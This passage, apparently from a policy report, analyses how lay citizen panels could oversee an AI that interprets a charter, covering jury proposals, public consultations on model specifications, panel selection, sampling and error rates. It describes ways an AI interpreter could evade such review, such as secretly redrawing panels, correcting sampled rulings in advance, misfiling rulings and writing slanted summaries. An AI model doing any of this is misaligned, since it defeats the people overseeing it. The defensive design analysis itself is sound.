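3. The same people deliberate conscientiously when they have time, information and some real influence.
4. A large random sample of citizens could therefore check a careless majority, as judges do now.
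5. The sample would be more diverse than a bench of judges, and no government would have chosen its members for their ideology.

The weak step is from the third claim to the fourth. The polls show that people learn and change their minds, but not that they reach correct decisions about rights. Fishkin claims only that their opinions become more thoughtful and informed. Ghosh accepts that a citizens' court should probably not replace judges if its decisions would be clearly worse.

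The Argentine legal philosopher Horacio Spector makes a similar proposal with a shorter argument. He says that choosing jurors by lot takes seriously the idea that all citizens are equally qualified to decide constitutional matters, and that jurors may notice rights violations that judges, as members of an elite, are unlikely to suffer. Zurn's *Judicial Review, Constitutional Juries and Civic Constitutional Fora* (2011) compares both plans with his own, which leaves cases to a specialist court and gives citizens a bigger role in amending the constitution.

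Gjesdal, in *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review*, builds on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument against judicial review. Both accept that basic rights need interpreting, that some have several reasonable interpretations, and that the only impartial way to choose among these is to vote. They also agree that the best voting system comes closest to giving every well-informed citizen's judgment an equal say. Waldron concludes that elected legislatures should decide. Gjesdal objects that legislators trade votes. A legislator who cares most about economic justice may vote against her own reading of another right in return for a colleague's support. Members of a panel that meets once to decide a single question have no other votes to trade.

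| Proposal | Who decides | When | What they decide | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | About 200 citizens, by a 60% majority | When another citizens' jury selects the case | Has the state violated a broad bill of rights? | Strikes down the law, unless parliament overrides the decision |
| Spector | 36 to 72 citizens | When a party to a case asks for a jury | Has a law violated an individual's rights? | Annuls the law but sets no precedent |
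| Gjesdal | A citizens' panel small enough for discussion, by simple majority | When the Supreme Court and the public are both deeply divided | Which reasonable interpretation should apply? | Can replace the court's decision |
| Zurn | Successive citizens' panels, then all voters | When citizens want to change the constitution | What should the constitution say? | Amends the text |

### Competence, consistency and the menu

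Critics doubt that ordinary citizens know enough law. Ghosh would recruit about 300 people, give them reading material and test them on it, expecting about 200 to remain. Three judges would define the issues, and the jurors would endorse a principle and a short statement of reasons. To make the task less technical, his bill of rights would include a phrase covering any substantial injustice, so that the bill's exact wording would not tightly constrain the jurors. In a 2010 version of the proposal, quoted by Zurn, he expects "less emphasis on textual interpretation". This answers the objection about competence by largely giving up on fidelity to the text. Ghosh's jurors could judge well whether the tax office's search was unjust, but they would have little reason to ask whether the clause forbade it.

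Zurn's main objection to citizens' juries is that they would rule inconsistently. He thinks they would be independent and would hear a wide range of opinions, but neither Spector's proposal nor Ghosh's clearly binds them to earlier decisions, and Spector models his on juries that nullify unjust laws case by case. Zurn therefore expects them to protect sympathetic people more than unsympathetic ones, although the constitution promises both the same rights. The experiments on lay judgment support him, but judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave way to sympathy, which suggests that a court of professionals would reduce the problem without removing it.

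Zurn argues that a court protecting a constitution inevitably adds to it, because a phrase such as "the freedom of speech" does not settle whether a law may limit campaign donations. He therefore proposes letting the court make such additions while giving citizens an easier way to overrule them by amendment. For a charter, this would work well against an unpopular ruling such as the tax search, but nobody would propose an amendment to stop the fraud scan, because people like it. An amendment also needs interpreting, and Zurn concedes in a note that a court might develop doctrine that departs from its plain content. He replies that the court would have no right to do so, but that gives citizens little protection if the court is permanent.

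The third objection concerns who frames the question. In Gjesdal's plan, judges and lawyers list the reasonable interpretations, and the panel can suggest additions. This keeps the citizens' task manageable, since they need only understand the arguments and rank the options. But whoever writes the list makes the most important judgment about fidelity by deciding which readings are defensible. If the interpreter listed "searches without a warrant are allowed in cases of grave need" as one of four reasonable readings, a panel that wanted the scan could choose it in good conscience. Someone other than the interpreter would have to write the list, and the panel should be free to find that a listed reading contradicts the text.

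Gjesdal's trigger would also miss the fraud ruling, because he would convene a panel only when the justices split narrowly and the public is bitterly divided. A single interpreter never splits five to four. An institution could imitate a split by briefing several copies of it differently, but the public would still not be divided over a ruling that almost everybody likes.

### Asking the public about an AI model's rules

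AI developers have also consulted the public about their models' founding documents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. Because the participants were choosing the rules, they had no existing text against which to check the model's behaviour.

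OpenAI tried something closer to a review in 2025, after pilot studies mentioned in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the method. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should behave, ranked four possible answers to each prompt by personal preference, and explained their choice. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model, given the Spec, separately ranked the same answers according to what it required.

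People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time if OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as its list of limitations suggests. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest.

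The 80% measures how often people's preferences matched a machine's reading of the text, not how often either matched the text itself. A disagreement could mean that people disliked what the Spec required or that the model had misread it. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and says this probably influenced the model's reading. A model that leans towards popular answers when the Spec is vague would agree with the public more often without being any more faithful to the text.

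OpenAI's own staff were probably the only people who judged fidelity directly. They distinguished "clarifications", where the public wanted something the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left unclear, from changes of principle. They could do so with some confidence because the reviewers had access to what the company calls the "gold-standard" intended interpretation. If a charter lasts for centuries, later reviewers will not be able to ask its drafters what they meant.

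*Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of public consultation among OpenAI's continuing investments, but no larger exercise seems to have followed in 2026. A small change to the 2025 method would make it much more informative. OpenAI could ask half the participants which answer they prefer, and give the other half the relevant passage of the Spec and ask which answer it requires. If the model's ranking matched the first group's answers but not the second's, the model would probably be following public taste rather than the text. Participants might still read their preferences into the passage, so close agreement between the two groups would not prove that the model had read it correctly.

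## Who is chosen for the panel

OpenAI itself recruited the people whose preferences it compared with its model's reading of the Model Spec. Nothing suggests that it picked them to make the model look good, but the operator of a permanent interpreter might be tempted to. Even if a panel sees the full record, hears both sides and votes in secret, it can still approve the fraud ruling because somebody excluded the people most likely to question it.

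### Four members out of twelve

Suppose the charter sends a ruling to a second panel if at least four of twelve members say that it contradicts the text. Suppose also that 30% of citizens distrust the interpreter, and that only they would look hard enough at a popular ruling to object. If a lottery draws the members from a large population, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least four of them are distrustful:

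$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{12}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of distrustful people in the pool, and each term in the sum is the chance of getting exactly $k$ of them. With $p = 0.3$, the answer is about 51%.

Now suppose somebody removes half of the distrustful people before the draw. Of every 100 citizens, 15 distrustful ones and 70 others remain, so $p$ falls to 15/85.

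| Distrustful people removed | Their share of the remaining pool | Chance of at least four on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 51% |
| A quarter | 24% | 33% |
| Half | 18% | 15% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 2% |

A single panel would not show whether distrustful people had been screened out, since a panel with two of them is common with or without screening. But over ten panels, distrustful people would fill about 36 of the 120 seats without screening and about 21 if screening removed half of the distrustful candidates. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so an auditor could detect it by surveying past members anonymously.

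### Registers and age limits

Choosing jurors at random is fair only if the list they are drawn from is fair. Southern officials in the United States regularly compiled jury summonses from voter lists that poll taxes, literacy tests and violence had largely cleared of Black citizens, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Diverse Juries More Reliable, Less Likely in Alabama Death Penalty*. Black citizens could also be excluded after the list was compiled. In *Brownfield v. South Carolina* (1903), the Supreme Court upheld an all-white jury's conviction of a Black man in a county where 80% of registered voters were Black. The chance of randomly drawing twelve white jurors from that register was about one in 244 million, so the exclusion must have happened between registration and the seating of the jury.

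Eligibility rules can have a similar effect while looking neutral. Kovalev reports in *Selection of Jurors and Lay Assessors in Comparative Perspective* that nearly all post-Soviet countries require jurors and lay assessors to be at least 25 or even 30. A Soviet chief justice defended the limit on the grounds that judging somebody's fate takes life experience. Kovalev suggests another motive. Young men have more often suffered arbitrary treatment by the police, so governments may expect them to be reluctant to convict. If so, the age limit excludes people because they distrust the police. Germany also sets the minimum at 25, so an age limit does not prove bad intent.

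### Screening for impartiality

In American capital trials, the court removes potential jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from imposing it, a practice called death qualification. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because Illinois had removed nearly half the jury pool for having qualms about executions, producing "a jury uncommonly willing to condemn a man to die", as quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Public Polls Show Growing Opposition to Death Penalty* (2026). The Court held that opponents who can set their belief aside must be allowed to serve.

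Even this narrower screen affects the verdict as well as the sentence, because the same jurors usually decide both. *Death Qualification in Black and White* cites a substantial body of research finding that jurors who pass the screen are more likely to convict than eligible citizens in general, and more likely to be white and male. Surveys from the 1990s suggest why they convict more readily. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, supporters of the death penalty were nearly twice as likely to say that freeing the guilty is worse than convicting the innocent.

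Lawyers can then narrow the panel further with peremptory challenges, which they need not explain. A study of capital trials in Jacksonville, Florida, found that death qualification excluded 33.8% of Black potential jurors and 15.5% of white ones. Together, death qualification and prosecutors' peremptory challenges kept two-thirds of otherwise eligible and willing Black women from serving (Death Penalty News, 2022). *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of race, but a lawyer whose motive is questioned can offer another reason, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it.

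The Supreme Court upheld death qualification in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). It reasoned that a jury is impartial if each member will apply the law conscientiously, whatever mix of opinions the members hold. Nahoum (2026) argues that the practice fails the Court's own test for whether a jury comes from a fair cross-section of the community.

The table above shows why the Court's definition would be inadequate for a charter panel. Every member could honestly promise to apply the clause even if an operator had excluded most of the people likely to check the interpreter's work. The operator could exclude them by asking a reasonable-sounding question, such as "Would you accept the interpreter's explanation of a technical term?" Anyone who answered "only after checking it" might look biased.

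### Volunteers, quotas and the software that picks them

Most citizens' assemblies cannot compel anyone to attend. Organisers usually invite a large random sample, ask those willing to serve about traits such as age, sex and education, and then draw a panel from these volunteers that meets quotas (de Azevedo and Gölz, *Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026). Quotas are necessary because some groups volunteer more readily than others, but they make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection (*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, 2025). If 200 people volunteer, 50 of them without a degree, and the organisers want 20 people without a degree on a panel of 40, each volunteer without a degree has a 40% chance of selection and each graduate about 13%.

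The calculation becomes much harder with several quotas at once. "Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition" (2020) warned that the software then in use could give people with certain combinations of traits almost no chance of selection. In "Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies" (*Nature*, 2021), Flanigan and colleagues addressed this problem with algorithms that make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. Organisers now use these algorithms widely.

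However, equal chances for individuals do not guarantee a fair panel. If 30% of volunteers distrust the interpreter, an organiser could set up a lottery that picks a panel of twelve with exactly three distrustful members 14 times out of 15, and otherwise picks a panel made up entirely of distrustful people. Every volunteer would have the same chance of selection, but only 7% of panels would contain at least four distrustful members, compared with 51% under a simple draw.

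De Azevedo and Gölz point out that many different lotteries give volunteers the same individual chances, and that the 2021 algorithms leave the choice between them to details of the software. They propose making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In principle, the organiser draws the right number of volunteers at random and starts again if the panel fails the quotas. That would take far too long in practice, so their program uses a shortcut that gives the same result, and it worked for 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries. Once the quotas are fixed, the method leaves the organiser no discretion. It also makes the panel hard to predict, and so harder to bribe in advance.

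Volunteers can still cheat by claiming to belong to a group that few people volunteer from. Under one widely used algorithm, volunteers who lie together can become almost certain to be selected as the pool grows. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their selection method resists this as well as any method can.

Selection algorithms do not directly correct for traits that have no quota. For example, people who distrust the interpreter may throw away an invitation to review it, and quotas for age or region would compensate only if distrust varied with age or region. Organisers could add a quota for trust based on an independent survey, although people can lie about their trust more easily than about their age. Organisers must also replace members who drop out, and an official who could choose the substitutes freely would have a second chance to shape the panel. *Alternates,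 Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose them.

### Seats that parties fill

In Sweden, political parties nominate lay judges in proportion to their seats on local councils, and three lay judges sit with one professional judge in criminal cases that could lead to prison. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, studied the Gothenburg District Court, which assigned lay judges to cases at random. Convictions of young defendants and of people with distinctly Arabic-sounding names rose substantially when the panel included members of the far-right Sweden Democrats. Because the assignment was random, the difference probably came from the lay judges and not from the cases. This is the most direct evidence in this report that changing who sits on a panel can change its decisions even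 when the procedure stays the same. Random assignment prevented anyone from choosing a biased panel for a particular defendant and allowed researchers to measure the bias, but it did not remove it.

Organised groups can put their members forward as lay judges in Germany, though candidates do not have to belong to a party. Interested people apply to their municipality, the council draws up a list with about twice as many names as there are posts, and a committee at the local court elects lay judges from it for five years. The committee often has to elect hundreds, and no member can know all the applicants, as Landkreis Peine's guide for applicants notes. Applicants are also scarce in many places, which makes it easier for a group to get its members elected.

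Before the 2023 election, the far-right party Freie Sachsen urged its 150,000 Telegram subscribers to apply as lay judges so that justice would not be left to "left-wing hobby judges", according to the German federal government (Bundesregierung 2026). taz's *Neue Regeln für Schöff:innen* quotes another line from the campaign, about outvoting "the green judge" who supposedly gives immigrants lighter sentences. Similar calls had circulated in 2018.

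Both lay assessors on a panel of three would have to come from the campaign to outvote the judge. If 5% of lay judges came from it, about one trial in 400 would have two such assessors and roughly one in ten would have at least one. Known cases are much rarer. North Rhine-Westphalia had 10,074 principal lay judges at the start of 2024 and had removed eight for anti-constitutional tendencies since 2017, according to Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Schutz demokratischer Rechtsstaatlichkeit* (2024). That count includes only those the courts caught. Haufe's *Reform soll Extremisten im Schöffenamt verhindern* reports that, according to the president of the lay judges' association, extremists often go unnoticed because deliberations are secret.

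In October 2026 the justice ministry published a draft law that would bar anyone who does not guarantee loyalty to the constitutional order from serving as a lay judge. It would also keep lay judges in office until their successors are elected. The election process requires a two-thirds majority in local councils, so a minority can currently block it (*Justizministerium legt Reformpläne für Richtergesetz vor*, 2026). Keeping lay judges in office would let the courts continue to run, but it would also give a minority that likes the current judges a new reason to block an election. A charter could avoid this by filling empty seats by lot whenever nominations fail.

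### Which member hears which case

Even a representative roster offers little protection if an official chooses who hears each case. If 18 of the 60 people on a roster are distrustful, the official could still pick twelve for the fraud ruling and leave out all 18. The Shaanxi judges who asked for cooperative assessors had this power.

Panels should therefore also be assigned to cases at random, and only after each case has its final place on the list. Otherwise the official could move a case until it reached a convenient panel.

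### When a machine runs the draw

An AI system would be a natural choice to run the register and the lottery, and the operator might offer the interpreter itself. But when any system draws the panel in private, nobody outside can tell how many draws took place. A random panel has a 51% chance of including four distrustful members, so somebody who secretly drew five panels and announced the most convenient one would have a 97% chance of avoiding such a panel, even though each draw could be perfectly random.

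The remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The institution freezes the pool, the quotas and the selection program, and publishes them.
2. It then takes random numbers from a source that neither it nor the interpreter controls and that it named beforehand, such as the following week's national lottery.
3. Anyone can run the program with those numbers and check that it produces the announced panel.

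Publishing the names in the pool would expose people to bribes and threats before they were chosen. The institution could instead publish coded entries that each person can recognise as their own, and give the full list to an independent auditor.

Recomputing the draw confirms that the panel was drawn correctly from the register, but not that the register is complete. To test that, an auditor could check whether citizens picked from another source appear in it. If 30% of citizens were distrustful, deleting half of them would remove 15% of all citizens, and a check of 30 people would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Bias in granting excuses would be harder to detect. The system could excuse people more readily if it expected them to object, and it could probably guess who would if it had read everybody's complaints. Somebody without access to its data should therefore handle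 the excuses and publish how many people asked to be excused and how many were.

Short terms without renewal would also help, because someone who serves once has no appointment to protect, unlike the Shaanxi assessor who kept quiet. The interpreter would have less time to learn how to persuade particular members. The institution would lose the kind of experience that lets German assessors recognise a judge's habits, but a permanent staff of advocates for the opposing reading could keep some of it.

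### Unscreened panels and biased members

Opponents of unscreened panels can reply that a lottery will seat people who would reject anything the interpreter wrote. If 5% of citizens were like this, they would do little harm, because only about one panel in 450 would have at least four of them. But the harm would be serious if all of the 30% who distrust the interpreter objected every time. Half of all faithful rulings would then go to a second panel, and a quarter would draw at least four objections from each panel.

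Distrust probably doesn't control panelists' objections so mechanically, since people's sympathies did not determine their answers in Kahan's experiments. The practice rulings in the protocol for one ruling could show how much distrust affects those objections. But using the results to exclude people would be dangerous, since supporters of literacy tests also claimed that the tests measured competence.

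Some exclusions are hard to avoid, such as people with a stake in the case or employees of the operator. Others are harder to apply, as the German dispute over lay judges' loyalty to the constitution shows. FAZ's *Neues Gesetz soll Verfassungstreue von Schöffen sicherstellen* reports that in 2023 an AfD politician objected to a loyalty rule in Baden-Württemberg because nobody had said who would decide whether an applicant was loyal. His party had an interest in the answer, but the question was fair. Under the new federal draft, the election committee could look through applicants' public social media profiles when it had doubts, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig will kommende Woche Gesetzentwurf für Reform des Richtergesetzes vorlegen* (2026). A machine could check the public profiles of every citizen in the register.

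The *Witherspoon* rule is a better model for a charter. People who distrust the interpreter should stay eligible unless they refuse to apply the clause. The same test should remove people who would accept whatever the interpreter said. Applying it to both sides can still skew the panel if one side is larger or admits its views more readily, so an official independent of the operator should apply the test and publish how many people each question removed.

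## How many rulings lay panels can review

Even a fairly chosen panel can review only a few rulings a year, while a machine interpreter could issue millions. What the panel learned about the rest would depend on how somebody picked the rulings it reviewed.

### What existing bodies manage

Juries decide few cases even in the countries best known for them. In the United States, plea bargaining settles almost all criminal charges before trial. In England and Wales, the magistrates' courts, which have no juries, completed 1,461,664 cases in 2025 and the Crown Court completed 114,406, according to the Ministry of Justice (2026). At most 7% or 8% of these cases could have reached a jury, and the real share is lower because many Crown Court defendants plead guilty.

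Even so, the courts are falling behind. The Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026) reports 80,829 open Crown Court cases on 30 June 2026. The magistrates' courts had another 380,230, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019, according to the ministry's *Courts data* (2026).

Governments are tempted to shorten such queues by using fewer jurors. The British government planned to have judges try many cases alone, then dropped the plan in October 2026. Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* reports that criminal barristers warned the remaining reforms will move 25,000 cases a year to magistrates, including 5,500 jury trials. A charter panel with a long queue would invite similar cuts, so the charter should set a minimum number of reviews.

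Lay people also have limited time. According to Rutherford, in *Jury trials are still under threat*, English magistrates get ten days' training and need to sit only 13 days a year. Suppose a panel of twelve needs two days to complete the protocol for one ruling, which adds up to 24 days of service. If each of Germany's roughly 60,000 criminal lay judges gave 13 days a year to this work, they could review 32,500 rulings, or about 0.3% of the output of an interpreter that issued 10 million.

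Meta's Oversight Board, whose members are experts, not lay people, reviews a much smaller share. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions for the year, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by board members Yoshino and Lemos, puts the total since the board began at just over 200 decisions.

The board gets round this partly by making recommendations about the rule behind a case. It advised Meta to allow more uses of the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely "martyr"), which had caused more removals than any other word. After Meta changed the rule, the board's data team measured a 19.5% rise in daily posts containing the word, in a sample of widely viewed posts. Other events may have contributed to the rise, but this one opinion probably affected more posts than all 65 decisions.

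A charter panel could do something similar if the interpreter had to state which reading of which clause each ruling relied on. Ten million rulings might rest on only a few thousand readings, and panels could review most of those. But this would miss rulings where the interpreter applied a sound reading wrongly or relied on a reading it had not stated.

### Three thousand rulings out of ten million

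Suppose the interpreter issues 10 million rulings a year and one in 1,000 is unfaithful. If $p$ is the share of unfaithful rulings and panels review $n$ rulings drawn at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one unfaithful ruling is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 95%. The total number of rulings hardly matters, so the same sample would do for an interpreter that issued 100 million. At 24 days of service per ruling, the reviews would take 72,000 days, or about 5,500 people serving 13 days each. A medium-sized country could manage that, but not the protocol's questionnaire for every sampled ruling, which would take 1.8 million people at 600 respondents each. The institution would have to reserve the questionnaire for rulings that panels had already questioned.

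A few unfaithful rulings on one subject can be harder to catch than many scattered ones. Suppose the interpreter misreads only the clauses on elections and issues 1,000 unfaithful rulings on them. Only one ruling in 10,000 is then unfaithful, and the same sample has a 26% chance of containing one. Raising that chance back to 95% would take about 30,000 reviews. Yet these 1,000 rulings might do more damage than 10,000 scattered ones, because they could decide who governs, and perhaps who controls the interpreter's operator.

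Sampling each subject separately requires far fewer reviews. If 20,000 rulings concern elections and one in twenty of those is unfaithful, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one unfaithful ruling. An institution that divided the charter into fifty subjects could review 59 rulings from each, fewer than 3,000 in total. However, someone has to sort the rulings by subject. If the interpreter did this and filed a ruling that postponed a vote under "public health", the election sample would miss it.

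### Most flags are wrong

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that panels recognise every unfaithful ruling they review. Suppose that 1% of rulings are unfaithful, and that panels flag 70% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the faithful ones. If panels review 10,000 rulings, they flag 70 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 990 of the 9,900 faithful ones. Only 70 of the 1,060 flags are right, or about 7 in 100. The panels are fairly competent, but most of their flags are wrong because faithful rulings greatly outnumber unfaithful ones. If only one ruling in 1,000 were unfaithful, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

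These error rates are not especially pessimistic. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students with 80 minutes of training spent up to ten minutes per case checking debt-collection cases against a list of California legal requirements. Without AI help, they rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects and 18% of the cases without them. At those rates, only about 4 in 100 flags in the example above would be right. The 73% comes from only 11 reviews of seriously defective cases, so it could easily be far off. But the students' questions, such as whether the debt was too old to sue over, had more definite answers than a dispute over what counts as a "search".

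If 93 of every 100 flags were wrong, an institution would probably learn to ignore them all. Retraining the interpreter after each flag would be worse, because it would mostly teach the interpreter to abandon faithful readings.

### What repeat panels can fix

The institution could send each flagged ruling to a fresh panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdict. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 rulings if panels make their mistakes independently.

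| Rule for a final flag | Unfaithful rulings flagged (of 100) | Faithful rulings flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right | Panel sittings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel flags it | 70 | 990 | 7% | 10,000 |
| A second panel agrees | 49 | 99 | 33% | 11,060 |
| A third panel also agrees | 34 | 10 | 78% | about 11,200 |
| Two panels out of three flag it | 78 | 277 | 22% | about 21,800 |

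Requiring three panels to agree takes little work and makes a flag fairly trustworthy, but it misses two-thirds of the unfaithful rulings. This rule suits decisions to strike down a ruling. A two-out-of-three vote catches the most unfaithful rulings, at about twice the work, and would be better for measuring how often the interpreter errs.

Panels drawn from the same public will not make independent mistakes, though. If a third of the 990 wrong flags concern rulings that nearly every panel would dislike, like the one on the kidnapping, those 330 rulings would be flagged again however many panels reviewed them. Even if every panel also flagged all 70 genuine errors, at most 18 flags in 100 would be right. And if the 30 unfaithful rulings that the first panels missed were popular, like the fraud ruling, later panels would miss them too. Adding panels would not correct these shared mistakes,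 but hiding the parties' identities and asking about the text separately might reduce them.

Shared briefing material can have the same effect. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test with four people and one paper is weak evidence, but if three panels read the same digest of a ruling, their agreement should probably count for less than three independent verdicts.

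### Ways to choose cases

| How the institution chooses | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating the overall error rate | Rare errors on one subject |
| Weighted to high stakes | Elections, imprisonment, the operator's own powers | Minor rulings that become precedents |
| When a losing party complains | Errors that hurt somebody who notices | Popular errors, and people who don't complain |
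| When a second AI flags a ruling | Searching all 10 million | Misreadings that both systems share |

Reviewing complaints uncovers many errors. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media platforms' decisions for users in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the panel that heard appeals over disability benefits overturned or changed 37% of decisions from 2021 to 2025, according to government data compiled by the advocacy group The Alberta Disability System Breakdown in *The Appeal Process That Caught 1 in 3 Errors* (2026). These figures don't measure the error rate across all original decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

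But many people never complain. Worledge and colleagues note that only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt-collection cases respond to the lawsuit. Some of the rest presumably have a good defence. Hardly anyone would complain about the fraud ruling either. The institution also can't control how many complaints arrive. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, and an organised group could overwhelm a charter panel with complaints about rulings it disliked.

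It makes sense to draw high-stakes rulings more often, provided the institution records each ruling's chance of selection. If election rulings are ten times as likely to be drawn as others, each one should count a tenth as much in any estimate of the overall error rate. Somebody still has to decide which rulings are important, and the fraud ruling might look like a minor consumer protection matter until the tax office relied on it.

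A second AI could read every ruling, but if it wrongly flagged just 1% of the faithful ones, it would send panels about 100,000 false alarms a year. That is three times as many rulings as all of Germany's criminal lay judges could review on the assumptions above. The AI would therefore have to rank the rulings, and panels would see only the highest-ranked ones.

Research on scientific peer review offers some evidence on what a second AI adds. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They judged 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper much more often than human reviewers did (20.9% against 3.4%), so three AI reviewers may provide fewer than three independent opinions. Misreadings that the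 second AI shared with the interpreter would never reach a panel. The institution could estimate how many it was missing by also sending panels a random sample of the rulings that the second AI had passed.

All of these methods draw on the same limited supply of panel reviews. If an institution could conduct only 3,000 reviews and used half of them for rulings chosen in other ways, the chance that the randomly selected rulings included an unfaithful one would fall from 95% to 78%, assuming one ruling in 1,000 was unfaithful. That loss seems acceptable, but random selection should keep a large share of the reviews because it is the hardest method for interested parties to steer.

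### When the interpreter chooses or summarises

An interpreter that picked the cases for its own review could leave out the doubtful ones. If it only learned in advance which cases the panels would see, it could quietly correct those rulings first, and the sample would look much better than the other 10 million. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that a "summary" decision covers a case in which Meta changed its mind after the board had selected it. Of the board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions. These reversals are good for the users concerned, but similar corrections by an interpreter would spoil an estimate of its error rate. The institution should therefore draw the sample after the interpreter has issued its rulings, and panels should judge each ruling as first issued.

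Panels can't read hundreds of pages for each ruling, so somebody will have to summarize them, and the summaries are a subtler danger. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written summaries of clinical records, which found omissions in 3.45% of cases and invented content in 1.47%. If an interpreter's summaries were about as good, some 100 of the 3,000 in the sample would leave something out, while only about three of the rulings would be unfaithful. Many of the omissions would be harmless, but *Flow-by-Flow* notes that a summary containing only true statements can still reverse the meaning of its source. A summary of the fraud ruling could accurately describe how the interpreter weighed privacy against a grave need but omit that the clause requires a warrant.

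### AI help that reviewers can check

Reviewers with too little time tend to let errors through. A creditor can get a default judgment when the debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for one, and must check it against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 of these requests, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects that should have prevented approval.

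They built an assistant to help with this work. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, copies out quotations, and discards any that don't appear in the file. It then writes a recommendation with links to the passages. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed twelve cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those who had it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. It helped most where they had to search many pages for a date or an amount.

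The assistant also reduced false alarms. Students using it rejected 9% of the cases without the most serious defects, compared with 18% for students working alone, and they caught slightly more of the seriously defective cases. If 1% of rulings are unfaithful, as in the earlier example, these rates would raise the share of correct flags from about 4 in 100 to about 8 in 100. Students sometimes followed the assistant's mistakes on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its errors.

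The form of the help seems to matter a good deal. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve the students' speed or quality.

It is often hard to tell whether AI help improves people's judgment or just changes it. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), company staff checked AI-made video advertisements for mistakes in how a product looked. When they could see an AI's findings, the majority marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked it wrong in 26% of the same scenes on average. The AI may have helped tired people notice real faults, since one reviewer's attention faded without it, or it may have led people to see faults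 that weren't there. The experiment can't separate these effects. A lay panel given an AI assistant could likewise flag rulings at twice the rate without anyone knowing whether it had become a better check on the interpreter.

A charter panel could use the safer parts of these designs. Its assistant would quote the clause, any definitions and the earlier rulings on the same words, with links to the originals. It would show its own recommendation only after the members had voted once, because people tend to defer to automated advice. The interpreter's operator should not supply the assistant. The assistant could quickly show members that the interpreter had treated the same kind of scan as a "search" in one ruling and not in another. It would help much less in deciding which ruling was right, since the answer may not be in any text it could quote. The Los Angeles students had some legal training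 and worked on fairly concrete questions, so an institution should first test the assistant on lay people, using the protocol's practice rulings.
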